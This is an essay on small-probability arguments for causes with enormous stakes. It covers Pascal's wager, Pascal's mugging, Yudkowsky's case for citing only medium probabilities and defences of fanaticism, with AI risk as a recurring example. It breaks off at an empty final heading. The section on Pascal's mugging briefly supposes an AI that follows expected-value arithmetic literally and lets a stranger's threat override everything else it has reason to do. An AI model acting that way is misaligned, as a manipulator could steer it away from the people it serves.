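# Should advocates argue from small probabilities of enormous impact?

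## Expected value, Pascal's wager and the small-probability argument

A small-probability argument is the claim that a cause deserves support however unlikely it is to matter, because the stakes are so large. People who campaign about existential risks (risks of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) have used it, and others in the same circles have asked them to stop. Much of the dispute arose around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small organisation that raised money for work on the dangers of advanced AI. When the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed SIAI, the interviewer mentioned people who thought the project worth funding even at an "infinitesimal probability of success". The exchange appears in *People neglect small probability events*, a 2011 discussion thread on the web forum LessWrong. The interviewer rejected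 the reasoning, calling it a Pascal's mugging.

Pascal's wager, named after the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal, is the earliest famous argument from a small probability of enormous impact. It depends on expected value, a calculation that Pascal helped to invent.

### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, give the example of a bet in which you receive $10 if a coin lands heads and pay $1 if it lands tails. Taking the bet has an expected value of (0.5 × $10) + (0.5 × −$1) = $4.50, and declining it has an expected value of zero. The standard rule in decision theory is to choose the option with the highest expected value, so a person who cares only about the money, and values every dollar equally, should take the bet.

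The same calculation applies to lives. Suppose one programme is certain to save 10^20 people, about twelve billion times the present population of the Earth. Another has one chance in 10^20 of saving 10^40 people, and otherwise saves nobody. Multiplying 10^40 by 10^-20 gives 10^20, so the two programmes have the same expected value, although the second will almost certainly achieve nothing. If the second could save 10^41 people, its expected value would be ten times that of the first. For any probability above zero, some number of lives is large enough to give the gamble a higher expected value than the certain rescue, a consequence that philosophers call fanaticism.

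Numbers this large appear in real arguments about the future. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), SIAI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky very loosely estimated that the galaxies within humanity's reach could one day support 10^80 centuries of life. On that estimate, a small increase in the chance of such a future has a higher expected value than anything a person could do for people alive today.

The coin bet's $4.50 is the average over many tosses, and no single toss pays that amount. The mathematician John Baez, quoted in the LessWrong thread, thought this limits the expected-value rule. Averages matter greatly to someone who makes the same small bet repeatedly, but a person with one large bet may be wise to be cautious. No one could repeat a one-in-10^20 gamble often enough to see its average. Decision theorists can defend the rule without relying on repetition by deriving it from axioms about consistent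 preferences, but a listener who balks at the second programme is not making an arithmetic error.

### Pascal's wager

Pascal, in *Pensées*, does not try to prove that God exists. He holds that reason cannot settle the matter, that everyone must nevertheless live one way or the other, and that the sensible course is to ask which way of living is the better bet. The standard reconstruction, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*, has three premises. One concerns the payoffs:

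| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | infinite | finite |
| Wager against God | finite | finite |

Another premise is that a rational person must give God's existence some probability, *p*, greater than zero. The last is that one should maximise expected value. Wagering for God then has an expected value of (∞ × *p*) + (a finite amount × (1 − *p*)), which is infinite, while wagering against God has a finite expected value, so one should wager for God.

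The size of *p* makes no difference as long as it is above zero, because any positive fraction of infinity is still infinite. A person who thinks God's existence as likely as not gets the same answer as a person who gives it one chance in a billion. Pascal concluded that "there is no time to hesitate, you must give all". This makes the argument useful for persuading doubters, who need to accept only that the probability isn't zero.

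The usual reply is the many-gods objection. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* recounts. Once the table includes a rival god who rewards his own worshippers forever and punishes Pascal's, each choice carries a chance of infinite gain and a chance of infinite loss, and the sum no longer has a defined answer. Believing in "some god or other" does not help much. Critics have imagined a god who rewards people for staying sceptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* point out that any other source of infinite reward, even one that is not a god, has the same effect. According to Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, perhaps the most common view of the wager is that this objection is decisive.

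Defenders of Pascal have excluded the stranger gods from the decision table as too improbable to consider. But the wager was supposed to work however improbable God might be, so if a defender can dismiss rival gods as unlikely, a doubter can dismiss Pascal's God for the same reason.

Infinite value creates a problem for the wager even without rival gods. Suppose a person decides to wager for God only if one particular ticket wins a million-ticket lottery. Hájek and Jackson note that this plan also has infinite expected value, because a millionth of infinity is infinite, so maximizing expected value gives no reason to prefer wagering outright. Classical versions of decision theory exclude infinite values. One could therefore regard the wager as a curiosity about infinity, with no bearing on causes whose stakes are enormous but finite.

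### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky replaced the infinite stakes of Pascal's wager with finite ones. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation for very large numbers, even the far smaller 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (three to the power of three to the power of three, and so on) more than seven trillion levels high.

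Yudkowsky was worried about Solomonoff induction, which assigns each hypothesis a probability based on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each additional binary digit halves the probability, so a hypothesis that takes twenty digits to specify starts at about one in a million. But a very short program can produce a number like 3^^^^3, so the stakes of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. An AI that followed the calculation literally would let the stranger's threat override everything else it had reason to do. Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no satisfactory explanation of what was wrong with the calculation.

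Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story for philosophers as a dialogue with easier numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the man has magic powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days in return. Multiplying 10^18 by 10^-16 gives an expected return of 100 happy days, or a net gain of 99 after subtracting the value of the wallet. Pascal protests that infinite values are known to produce paradoxes. The mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over the wallet.

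The replies to the wager are much weaker when the payoff is finite. Nobody can dismiss the mugger's offer by refusing to admit infinite values. The counterpart of the many-gods objection is that the mugger might kill the people only if he *does* get the money, but with finite stakes the two possibilities cancel only if they are exactly equally likely. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that they are not, because people do what they say they will do somewhat more often than chance would predict. If that makes the mugger's stated threat even minutely more likely than its opposite, multiplying the difference by 3^^^^3 still gives a number that far outweighs five dollars.

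Unlike the wager, the finite version has a break-even point. If Bostrom's Pascal had put the probability below one in 10^18, he should have kept his wallet. The mugger can respond by promising more, but Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, observes that a listener's confidence may fall as the promised sum rises. Bostrom's own Pascal reasons like this early in the dialogue, when he finds a promise of 20,000 livres much less credible than a promise of 100. If doubt grows faster than the promise, no promise is large enough. Yudkowsky later objected to Bostrom's figures because he was willing to give a random stranger less than one chance in 10^18 of having such powers. He thought the puzzle needed far larger numbers to work. Whether anyone *must* become more doubtful in proportion to numbers of that size is still in dispute.

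Both versions of Pascal's mugging involve a stranger with a ridiculous story. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) presents one without magic, in which the mugger relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday act, such as buying someone a pint, will affect it. By then, people were already using "Pascal's mugging" for almost any charitable appeal with high stakes. Yudkowsky came to regret the phrase for that reason, since high stakes do not make a probability low.

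### The scale of probabilities

How close a real appeal comes to Pascal's mugging depends a good deal on the probability involved, and writers use "small" for probabilities that differ by many orders of magnitude. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, starts from a rate of about one jet-engine failure per 400,000 flight hours and puts the risk of engine failure on a typical flight at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. (The lower figure seems more accurate, since two engines running for two hours at that rate give one in 100,000.) He treats one in a million as a comfortable upper limit on the chance that an engine failure brings down a given flight, yet pilots prepare for engine failure before every take-off.

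| Probability | Example |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Guessing the last digit of a stranger's telephone number |
| 1 in 100 | Winning a raffle with one of its hundred tickets |
| 1 in 1,000 | Ten coin tosses that all land heads (1 in 1,024) |
| 1 in 100,000 | An engine failure on an airline flight, at the low end of Lewis's range |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Twenty coin tosses that all land heads (1 in 1,048,576) |
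| 10^-16 | The chance that Bostrom's Pascal gives to the mugger's promise |
| 10^-20 | No everyday event; guessing a twenty-digit number at the first attempt |

In this debate, a medium probability is one large enough to weigh in ordinary planning, roughly one per cent or more, though authors draw the line in different places. Readers can easily underestimate how far below that the bottom of the table is. One in a million is ten thousand times smaller than one per cent, and 10^-20 is a hundred trillion times smaller than one in a million.

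A probability also needs a time span. A risk of one in 100 per century is the same as a risk of one in 5.2 billion per minute, according to *Pascal's mugging*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. A person who ignored every risk below one in a billion would therefore take the danger seriously if it were stated per century but not if it were stated per minute. A campaigner who quotes a figure may mean the chance of the catastrophe, the chance that a project prevents it, or the chance that one more donation makes the difference.

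### Choosing and advocating

Whether a person should act on a small probability is a separate question from whether an advocate should ask others to. Suppose a woman who has studied a rare kind of catastrophe for years concludes that giving £1,000 to a research group has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a hundred million lives, or a hundred lives in expectation. She gives the money. She knows what her estimate is based on and how much she trusts it, and the money is her own.

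Later she asks a stranger for the same sum. The stranger says the chance must be far smaller than one in a million, and she replies that even a tiny chance is worth £1,000 when so many lives are at stake. The stranger has not seen her evidence and cannot tell her apart from the next caller, who warns of a different catastrophe and claims that even more lives are at stake. One could think her own gift entirely reasonable and still think she should not have made that argument to the stranger. Conversely, a cautious person who would never stake her own savings on a long shot might do nothing wrong in laying out the odds for a foundation that has decided to fund long shots.

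Philosophers drew a similar distinction about Pascal's original wager. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the wager could succeed as an assessment, by showing that believers are better off, even if it failed to persuade because nobody can come to believe something simply by deciding to. Advocacy also raises considerations that someone choosing alone can ignore, such as what listeners infer from the kind of argument they hear.

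There are four main views about what advocates should do. Yudkowsky, replying in the LessWrong thread, wanted campaigners to argue for medium probabilities of large effects and never to fall back on the claim that a small probability would be enough. Others think that a small probability is enough when the stakes are vast, and that advocates may say so. GiveWell's interviewer wanted SIAI to show that it was credible and had a workable approach before giving any weight to the size of the potential impact. This is a version of the view that no probability counts until evidence supports it. Lewis thinks most of the small probabilities in question are ordinary risks, like those people already admire pilots for preparing for.

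## The case for arguing only from medium probabilities

Yudkowsky wrote in the thread *People neglect small probability events* that he kept telling people at the Singularity Institute never to respond to the claim that the risk from AI is small by saying that even a small probability is worth addressing.

Yudkowsky gave three reasons for not arguing from small probabilities. The first, which was the topic of the thread, is that listeners may ignore any possibility below some threshold of likelihood, however much is at stake. If they do, they will ignore a campaigner who concedes that the probability is small, even if her arithmetic is right. Second, he thought arguing this way sounds like an attempt to shut down debate over the probability, since nothing the listener says about the likelihood could then matter. Third, he thought people are more likely to argue this way when defending a weak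 argument than a strong one, which listeners may sense.

All three concern how the reply comes across, so a campaigner could accept them and still privately believe that one chance in a million is enough. Some invented figures illustrate the point about weak arguments. Suppose a listener thinks that half of all campaigners have strong evidence, and that 10% of those with strong evidence would ever say "even a small probability is worth addressing", compared with 60% of those with weak evidence. On hearing the reply, the listener should lower the chance that this campaigner has strong evidence from 50% to about 14%. If campaigners with strong evidence took Yudkowsky's advice and only 1% of them still said it, the chance would fall below 2%. Yudkowsky claimed only that listeners "may" notice the pattern.

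In a later essay, *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky also worried about the people such arguments recruit. He thought someone who really believes a danger has only a tiny chance of mattering will drift to more rewarding work. Someone who stays probably doesn't believe the tiny figure, and he did not want people with such divided beliefs handling dangerous technology.

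### Disputing the estimate

Yudkowsky wrote in the thread, "Existential risks from AI are not under 5%." He thought the claim that the risk is small works on listeners as "an instant-win knockdown argument" unless someone counters it, and he wanted SIAI's people to counter it "directly and aggressively".

This gives a campaigner more to prepare. She would only need to describe the stakes if any probability were enough, but she needs reasons to say that the risk is above 5%. Yudkowsky's comment did not give any. Another participant asked for a post from SIAI summarising the evidence, including the arguments for a "hard takeoff" (an AI's abilities growing far beyond human level in a short time) and for thinking that only a narrow range of goals would make such an AI safe.

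In an online exchange with the novelist Greg Egan, Yudkowsky put the odds of badly made AI wiping out humanity at "easily" more than 10%. He said that if someone could make a good case that the probability was under 1% or so, AI would probably be the wrong use of extra resources, because other neglected existential risks such as nanotechnology would be more important. He would then drop AI "until everything more realistic has been handled". A sceptic therefore knows roughly what she has to show, and that showing it would change his priorities.

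One commenter in the original thread argued that people have no way to settle whose estimate of the chance that civilisation ends is right. Nobody can rerun history to count how often it happens, and a betting market would not help because one side could never collect. Somebody replied that being unsure of an estimate does not change the estimate. That is a fair reply for a person making her own decision, because she has to act on some figure, however shaky. It helps a campaigner less, because she needs to bring the listener's figure closer to hers. Unless they share some evidence, contesting the estimate "aggressively" may amount to each of them repeating a number.

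### Arguing from the difficulty of the topic

An SIAI supporter replied in the same thread that they would rather avoid debates over probability. The supporter agreed with Yudkowsky that the risk was not under 5%, so the two disagreed only about what to tell other people.

The supporter starts from existential risks in general, arguing that if any of them are "noticeable", it is extremely important to spend resources on them. In the supporter's view, most are fairly simple to understand after some effort and already receive reasonable attention or soon will, but AI stands out because it is so hard to understand. The supporter found it very difficult to rigorously estimate the probability of danger from AI, and thought that such ignorance was itself dangerous and therefore a reason to fund more research. The supporter would not seriously discuss AI with anyone who did not first take an interest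 in existential risks generally.

This approach avoids some of what Yudkowsky disliked. The campaigner never concedes that the risk is small, and the research she asks for might show that it is negligible. But she still has no answer for a listener who puts the risk at one in a billion. Her case starts from *noticeable* risks, so she must eventually show that AI is one of them, which is the debate she hoped to avoid. The subject's difficulty is not enough to show this, since people understand many harmless subjects badly. The approach seems best suited to listeners who already accept that the danger is real, the audience the supporter had in mind. The supporter did not claim that it worked better than Yudkowsky's approach, and admitted to not having thought the matter through.

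### The displacement argument

Yudkowsky also had a reason that does not depend on how listeners react. In a later LessWrong thread about existential risk charities, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that many readers thought an argument like Pascal's mugging was enough to show that a charity was outstanding. Yudkowsky asked who these readers were and restated his position that medium-probability ways of reducing existential risk exist, and that they will "knock any low-probability interventions off the table" if money can move freely between the two. Once that is established, he said, it is "logically rude" to argue that a probability can be arbitrarily tiny, because anyone who does so has stopped responding to evidence about the world.

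Two hypothetical projects illustrate the displacement. Each costs £10 million and, if it succeeds, will prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise kill ten billion people.

| | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10^-3 | 10^10 | 10,000,000 |
| Project B | 10^-9 | 10^10 | 10 |

A donor who gives the £10 million to Project B saves ten lives in expectation, when giving it to Project A would save ten million. B's campaigner might add that the catastrophe would also prevent the births of 10^30 future people. That raises B's expected value to about 10^21 lives, but it also raises the expected value of A, which aims to prevent the same catastrophe, to about 10^27. A is still a million times better, because larger stakes multiply both figures equally.

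A donor can accept this without rejecting expected value or deciding what to do about fanaticism. Even someone who would take any gamble with a high enough payoff should fund Project A. Nothing in the arithmetic is specific to medium probabilities, either. Neither project reaches 1%, and a third project with a 10% chance of success would displace A just as A displaces B. Displacement only ranks projects against each other, so a campaigner who wants a cut-off needs another reason for it.

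The calculation assumes that the two projects have equal stakes. If Project B could save more than a million times as many lives as Project A, it would have the higher expected value. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky proposed comparing existential risk projects by how much they raise the "probability of an ok outcome", meaning a good long-term future for civilisation, instead of by how many lives they could save. Every project then has the same stakes, and a campaigner cannot strengthen her case by claiming larger ones.

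That argument works for dangers to humanity's future, but not for Pascal's mugger, who can always promise a million times more than the best rival project. Yudkowsky accepted this limit. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he applied the argument only to effects no larger than the known universe.

Displacement also requires the likelier projects to exist. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky said that people living at a time when the whole future depends on their choices should expect a "smorgasbord of opportunities" to affect it, though he called this a "rough intuitive stance". The earlier essay lists technologies that might decide humanity's fate: AI, nanotechnology, advanced biotechnology, brain-computer interfaces and the enhancement of human intelligence. These could matter enormously, but a donor also needs a project with a fair chance of changing how one of them turns out. For example, AI could have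 a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe while every available project had less than one chance in a million of preventing it.

### When money cannot move

Yudkowsky himself noted an exception, admitting that people who donate to efforts against asteroids "cannot be persuaded to just donate to FAI instead". FAI (Friendly AI) is his term for an advanced AI with goals that are good for people.

Suppose a retired astronomer will either give £10 million to Project B, which tracks asteroids, or spend it on a yacht. She has no interest in Project A, so telling her that A is a million times better would achieve nothing. Giving the money to B would save ten lives in expectation, or 10^21 if the campaigner also counts future generations. Since A would not get the money either way, displacement is no reason for the campaigner to keep quiet about either figure.

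Much funding is restricted in this way. A space agency cannot spend its asteroid budget on biosecurity, and a foundation's charter may limit it to one disease. With these audiences, the campaigner has to rely on Yudkowsky's other reasons. The astronomer may still take "even a small probability is enough" as an attempt to end the discussion, or as a sign that the asteroid project has little else in its favour.

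The campaigner can often redirect her own time more easily than the astronomer's money. If she could spend the afternoon raising funds for Project A from someone else, spending it on the astronomer displaces that work. A friend who happens to be at dinner with the astronomer has no such alternative.

### When likelier options run out

Even when money can move, Project A may not be able to use all of it well. Suppose A's first £10 million buys a one-in-1,000 chance of success, and each further £10 million adds half as much as the one before. After £200 million, twenty halvings would have reduced the gain from the next £10 million by a factor of about a million, to slightly less than one chance in a billion, and Project B would become the better choice. If each instalment instead added 90% as much as the previous one, A would remain the better choice until it had received about £1.3 billion.

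How soon a small-probability project deserves money therefore depends on how quickly the better projects get all the money they can use. A campaigner for B could make a respectable case to a very rich donor who had already funded every project more likely to succeed. Her case would rest on what was left to fund, so she would have to show that the likelier projects had no use for more money.

Yudkowsky said less about what to do if no likelier project exists. His fullest answer is in a comment that opens with "PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS". He wrote that there ought to be at least one effort against existential risk with better than a one-in-2,000 chance of saving the world, "or if not, you ought to make one". He added that people who know they can't start such a project should give money to anyone launching a new one, as long as its chance of success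 "is not known to be this small".

Almost any new project would meet the proviso, because nobody knows a new project's odds. Trying an untested idea makes some sense when all the tested ones are nearly hopeless, because the attempt may reveal something better. But a one-in-100 project may not exist, however determined people are to find one.

In *Being Half-Rational*, Yudkowsky rejects any rule of reasoning that would doom the planet if a high-stakes danger turned out to be real. His own norm against arguing from small probabilities does not obviously pass that test. Suppose astronomers found a large object heading for the Earth, and the best available defence had one chance in 100,000 of working. A campaigner who followed the norm could not ask for the money to build it. A concern about displacing better efforts would not rule out her request, because there would be none to displace. Yudkowsky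 himself says that efforts with no effect on the far future cannot justify giving up tiny chances of reducing existential risk. His only reason for thinking people need not keep track of those chances is that he expects better ones to be available.

He would probably distrust the astronomers' figure. He warns in the essay that people can make every plausible project seem implausible by adjusting their estimates downward from what the evidence suggests at first sight. He complains, for example, that they list everything that must go right for a project to succeed but leave out the other ways it could succeed. This may well explain many reported cases in which only tiny chances remain, but it doesn't rule out a case in which the chances really are tiny.

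A commenter defending his position in another LessWrong discussion drew the line differently. The commenter wrote that it would be silly to work on supervolcanoes when engineered diseases were much more likely to cause extinction. But if humanity's chance of survival were only one in 100, it would be just as wrong to give up and spend the remaining years playing sudoku. The commenter would stop working on existential risk only if the odds were absurdly small, such as raising the chance of survival from one in 10^(10^100) to five in 10^(10^100). On this reading, anti-Pascalian reasoning is mostly advice about choosing between ways to protect the future, and a person with only poor options should still take the best of them.

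### Where Yudkowsky draws the line

Yudkowsky never set out a single threshold. He reacted to particular figures as people raised them, and the figures measure different things.

| Probability | What it measures | His reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | A one-time danger, such as an asteroid strike | Much too high to drop from a major strategic calculation, but he would be uncomfortable building his life around it |
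| 7% | The chance that a line of work prevents an AI catastrophe | A reasonable basis for action |
| 1% | The chance that AI wipes out humanity | Below this, he would put other existential risks first |
| 0.1% | Any one-time possibility | He is usually happy to drop it |
| 1 in 2,000 | The chance that a long-term project saves the world | He would not take the project on, though he sometimes avoids dangers this small |
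| 1 in 10,000 | The chance of a huge payoff from a life plan | Anyone who chases it is almost certain to fail |

One reader took him to mean that one per cent is an ordinary probability for an existential risk and that one in 10,000 is effectively Pascalian. That reading fits the table but leaves open how to treat probabilities between the two, which differ by a factor of 100.

Yudkowsky's reasons for ignoring the smallest probabilities vary in quality. He rejected one-in-10,000 gambles because a person who plans her life around them is "almost certainly doomed in practice". A reader of the essay replied that you "might even say doomed 9,999 out of 10,000 times". This is a good objection, since an expected-value calculation already accounts for the likely failure. Yudkowsky's remark about attention is more persuasive. Someone who panics at every 0.01% chance of something big will probably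 run into dozens of them and have no time left for a danger whose probability is large at face value. If fifty of these 0.01% chances are independent, the probability that at least one is real is about 0.5%.

The words "one-time" also matter, because a hundred independent dangers with a probability of 0.1% each add up to a chance of about 9.5% that at least one will strike. Yudkowsky allowed for this, saying he would be more tempted to group similar risks together and work on stopping them all when the probability is as well defined as it is for asteroids.

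Another commenter thought a probability becomes Pascalian when it is too small for anyone to assert meaningfully, rather than when it falls below a fixed size. Suppose humanity's future were secure unless one particular person won the lottery. The chance would be far below anything in the table, but people could calculate it, so the commenter would not call it Pascalian to worry about the draw. This seems a better guide for advocates than a fixed percentage, because a campaigner can show where lottery odds come from but usually can't do the same for a one-in-a-billion chance of some unprecedented disaster.

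Yudkowsky also used a different standard for speaking out than for choosing his own work. Asked about a 10% chance of an asteroid strike, he said he would keep working on Friendly AI even if an asteroid large enough to wipe out humanity were on its way, it might be stoppable, and nobody was doing anything about it. But in that case he would be "screaming pretty loudly about the asteroid on the side". If it threatened only one country, he would make sure he wasn't there and carry on working.

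### Stated and believed probabilities

The 7% in the table comes from a recorded talk, mainly about estimating how much new information is worth, that applied the method to the dangers of advanced AI. A critic had cited the talk as an example of the reasoning that Yudkowsky claimed to reject. By this time SIAI had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The speaker multiplied four estimates: an 80% chance that people eventually build advanced AI, an 80% chance that it kills everyone if it has no safeguards, a 40% chance that people create the safeguards, and a 30% chance that they succeed because of current work. The product is 7.7%, which Yudkowsky gave as 7%. Yudkowsky did not necessarily agree with the result, but said that people start internet companies on similar odds.

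This is the probability that the whole line of work succeeds. A single donation can raise it only slightly, and Yudkowsky did not count that as Pascal's wager. His norm applies to large projects and to the broad course of history. He also did not want campaigners to claim a large chance that Friendly AI matters and then a tiny chance that MIRI would help create it, a habit he called "a wrongheaded attempt at modesty".

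The critic, replying to *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, objected that a donor who uses the 30% figure must believe there is a 30% chance that humanity survives with this organisation and dies without it. The critic thought that probability should be very low for an organisation that had done nothing else impressive, and added that most start-ups fail even when they aren't attempting the impossible. In the critic's view, the probability that matters is the one the donor believes. The critic imagined a "Pascal Scam" in which someone claims a 50% chance that 10^30 people will die unless he receives a lot of money. The audience doesn't believe the 50%, but pays anyway because the number of lives is so large.

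This is a serious difficulty for Yudkowsky's norm. A campaigner who must never argue from a small probability has a motive to come up with a medium one, and the enormous stakes can still persuade people who don't believe the medium estimate. Yudkowsky recognized the first problem. He was suspicious of the two 80% estimates because they looked so moderate, and he said estimates often look that way when someone unconsciously shapes an argument to sound reasonable.

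A stated estimate at least gives critics something to correct. If the last of the four figures should be one in 1,000 instead of 30%, the product falls to about one in 3,900. Before he watched the recording, Yudkowsky had promised to disown its argument on MIRI's behalf if the probability it gave was no higher than one in 2,000.

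## The case for arguing from small probabilities

Yudkowsky's argument depended on there being likelier ways to protect the future. Defenders of small-probability arguments think an advocate doesn't need likelier ways, because the future could be so large that a tiny improvement in its chances is worth more than almost anything else a person could achieve.

### Astronomical stakes

Bostrom, who wrote the dialogue between Pascal and the mugger, also produced the best-known estimates of how many people could live in the future. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that very advanced technology could support an enormous population of happy people in the part of the universe that humanity can reach. Every year of delay in colonising it therefore means that a huge number of good lives are never lived. He nevertheless advised utilitarians, who want to produce as much welfare as possible, to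 put safety before speed and maximise the probability that colonisation happens at all.

If a hypothetical civilisation could flourish for a billion years, starting one year sooner would add a billionth to its value. Lowering its risk of extinction by one percentage point would add 1% in expectation, as much as starting ten million years sooner.

In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom estimated that an interstellar civilisation could support the equivalent of at least 10^52 human lives, in the form of minds running on computers. He argued that even if this estimate had only a 1% chance of being correct, reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point", or 10^-20, would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. But a 1% chance of 10^52 lives is 10^50 lives in expectation, and multiplying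 that by 10^-20 gives 10^30, as participants in the forum thread *help me understand this expected value calculation* worked out. Bostrom therefore understated his own result by a factor of ten billion.

The paper also gives a more cautious version, which leaves out space colonisation and digital minds. Thorstad quotes this version at the start of *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series arguing that such estimates are inflated.

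| Lives at stake | Reduction in existential risk | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16, without space colonisation or digital minds | 10^-8 (a millionth of a percentage point) | 10^8 |
| 10^50, after giving the 10^52 estimate a 1% chance | 10^-20 | 10^30 |

A sceptic gains little by arguing that the larger estimate is too high. Even if 10^52 is a million times too high, the result is still 10^24 lives, down from 10^30.

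The reductions in risk are a weaker point, because neither is an estimate of what a particular project would achieve. Greaves and MacAskill have since estimated what some reductions would cost. A project with one chance in 10^20 of preventing a catastrophe may have a similar chance of causing one, for example by distracting someone from more useful work. If the two chances are equal, the project's expected value is zero, and nobody can compare chances that small with any confidence. A campaigner who claims a larger reduction can more easily show that her project does more good than harm.

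*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) finds a "decidedly fanatical tinge" in this kind of case for reducing existential risk. The argument suggests that people should pass up chances to do enormous good to change a probability by something like 10^-30. In Bostrom's thought experiment "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal hands over his wallet after reasoning in much the same way.

### Ruling high stakes in

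Most people who defend acting on small probabilities have in mind probabilities much larger than 10^-20. One philosopher sympathetic to longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority) argues that a 1% credence, or degree of belief, in a high-stakes picture of the future is enough reason to take it into account.

Suppose a donor is unsure which of two models of the future is right. She gives 99% credence to a modest model, on which extinction would mean the loss of 10^10 lives, and 1% to an expansive model, on which it would mean the loss of 10^16. The expected loss is (0.99 × 10^10) + (0.01 × 10^16), or about 10^14 lives, which is ten thousand times the loss on the model she is almost sure is right.

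Now suppose a critic persuades her to lower her credence in the expansive model to 0.1%. The expected loss is still about 10^13 lives. Showing that a hypothesis is unproven, or even probably false, therefore does little to lower the expected stakes. To lower them much, the critic has to show that the hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely, or find an opposite possibility of similar size that cancels it, such as a substantial chance that the long future would be terrible.

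Toby Ord and colleagues made the related point in 2010 that when a calculation puts the risk of a disaster very low, the chance that the calculation is wrong can add more risk than the calculation itself reports. For example, physicists might put the chance of an experiment destroying the Earth at one in a billion. If one in 1,000 such calculations contains a serious mistake, and the experiment would have a 1% chance of disaster when the calculation is mistaken, the possibility of a mistake alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the physicists' figure.

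One reader of the philosopher's argument objected that everyone has to give a tiny probability to something. Someone who gives a 10% chance to a future of millions of centuries must think that humanity would be very safe in most of them. She would then have to give extinction in one such distant century a probability so tiny that she sounds overconfident herself.

The reader later withdrew the objection after realising that the risk could fall quite slowly. Suppose that humanity survives the first century, and that the risk of extinction is 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving *N* centuries is then 1/*N*. None of these numbers looks absurd, yet the expected number of centuries is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which has no upper limit. But the reader may have withdrawn the objection too soon. The sum grows so slowly that it reaches only about 17 centuries if the Earth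 becomes uninhabitable after a billion years. The model gives astronomical stakes only if later centuries contain far more people than earlier ones, or if humanity leaves the Earth.

The philosopher's argument also differs from Pascal's wager because it fails if the listener's credence is low enough. A credence of 10^-12 in the expansive model yields only 10^4 expected lives, far fewer than the modest model does. The philosopher accepts that people may sincerely hold credences that low, and dismisses Pascal's mugger for this reason. An advocate using this argument must still show that her scenario deserves a credence of around 1%.

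A recent argument for AI safety by the same philosopher shows how this works in practice. Its premises ask for very little:

- Humanity will develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, sooner or later.
- Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
- Nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it.
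- People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or of humans losing control of their future, and a 1% chance of such a technology within a decade is enough to make the risk credible.

The philosopher concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions. This is much easier to defend than Yudkowsky's claim that the risk is above 5%, because listeners only have to admit that they aren't sure, without accepting any figure for the chance of extinction. The argument is aimed at people who think the subject isn't worth discussing. The 1% is at the bottom of the medium range, so someone could accept it without coming close to fanaticism.

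An AI researcher replied that the chance of superintelligence within a decade was well under 1%, because existing language models lacked abilities it would need. Another reader put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million, which they thought justified some investigation but nothing urgent. New evidence about AI could settle these disagreements. But the researcher also objected that even if everyone agreed on 1%, safety work might be a poor use of money if plenty of people were already doing it or if it was unlikely to succeed. The philosopher's argument is a reason to consider the risk, but it leaves open how much anyone should spend on it.

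### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

An advocate can't appeal to a 1% chance of the danger if her listener puts it at one in a trillion. To maintain that the cause deserves support however small the chance, she has to rely on something close to fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that denying fanaticism is worse than accepting it.

Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two charities. A gift of $2,000 to the first will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The second studies how to run computations on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that giving it the money will lead to a discovery, which would otherwise never be made, that allows infinitely many blissful lives. Even if that chance is one in 10^100, the gift to research has the higher expected value. Wilkinson admits that he finds this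 conclusion counterintuitive, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. He cites, for example, a study in which mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance.

Fanaticism requires only a large enough finite prize, not an infinite one. Deriving it from the expected-value rule would not persuade people who reject the rule, so Wilkinson argues from weaker principles. He still assumes that an outcome's value is the total value of all the lives in it, with no upper limit.

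#### A chain of good trades

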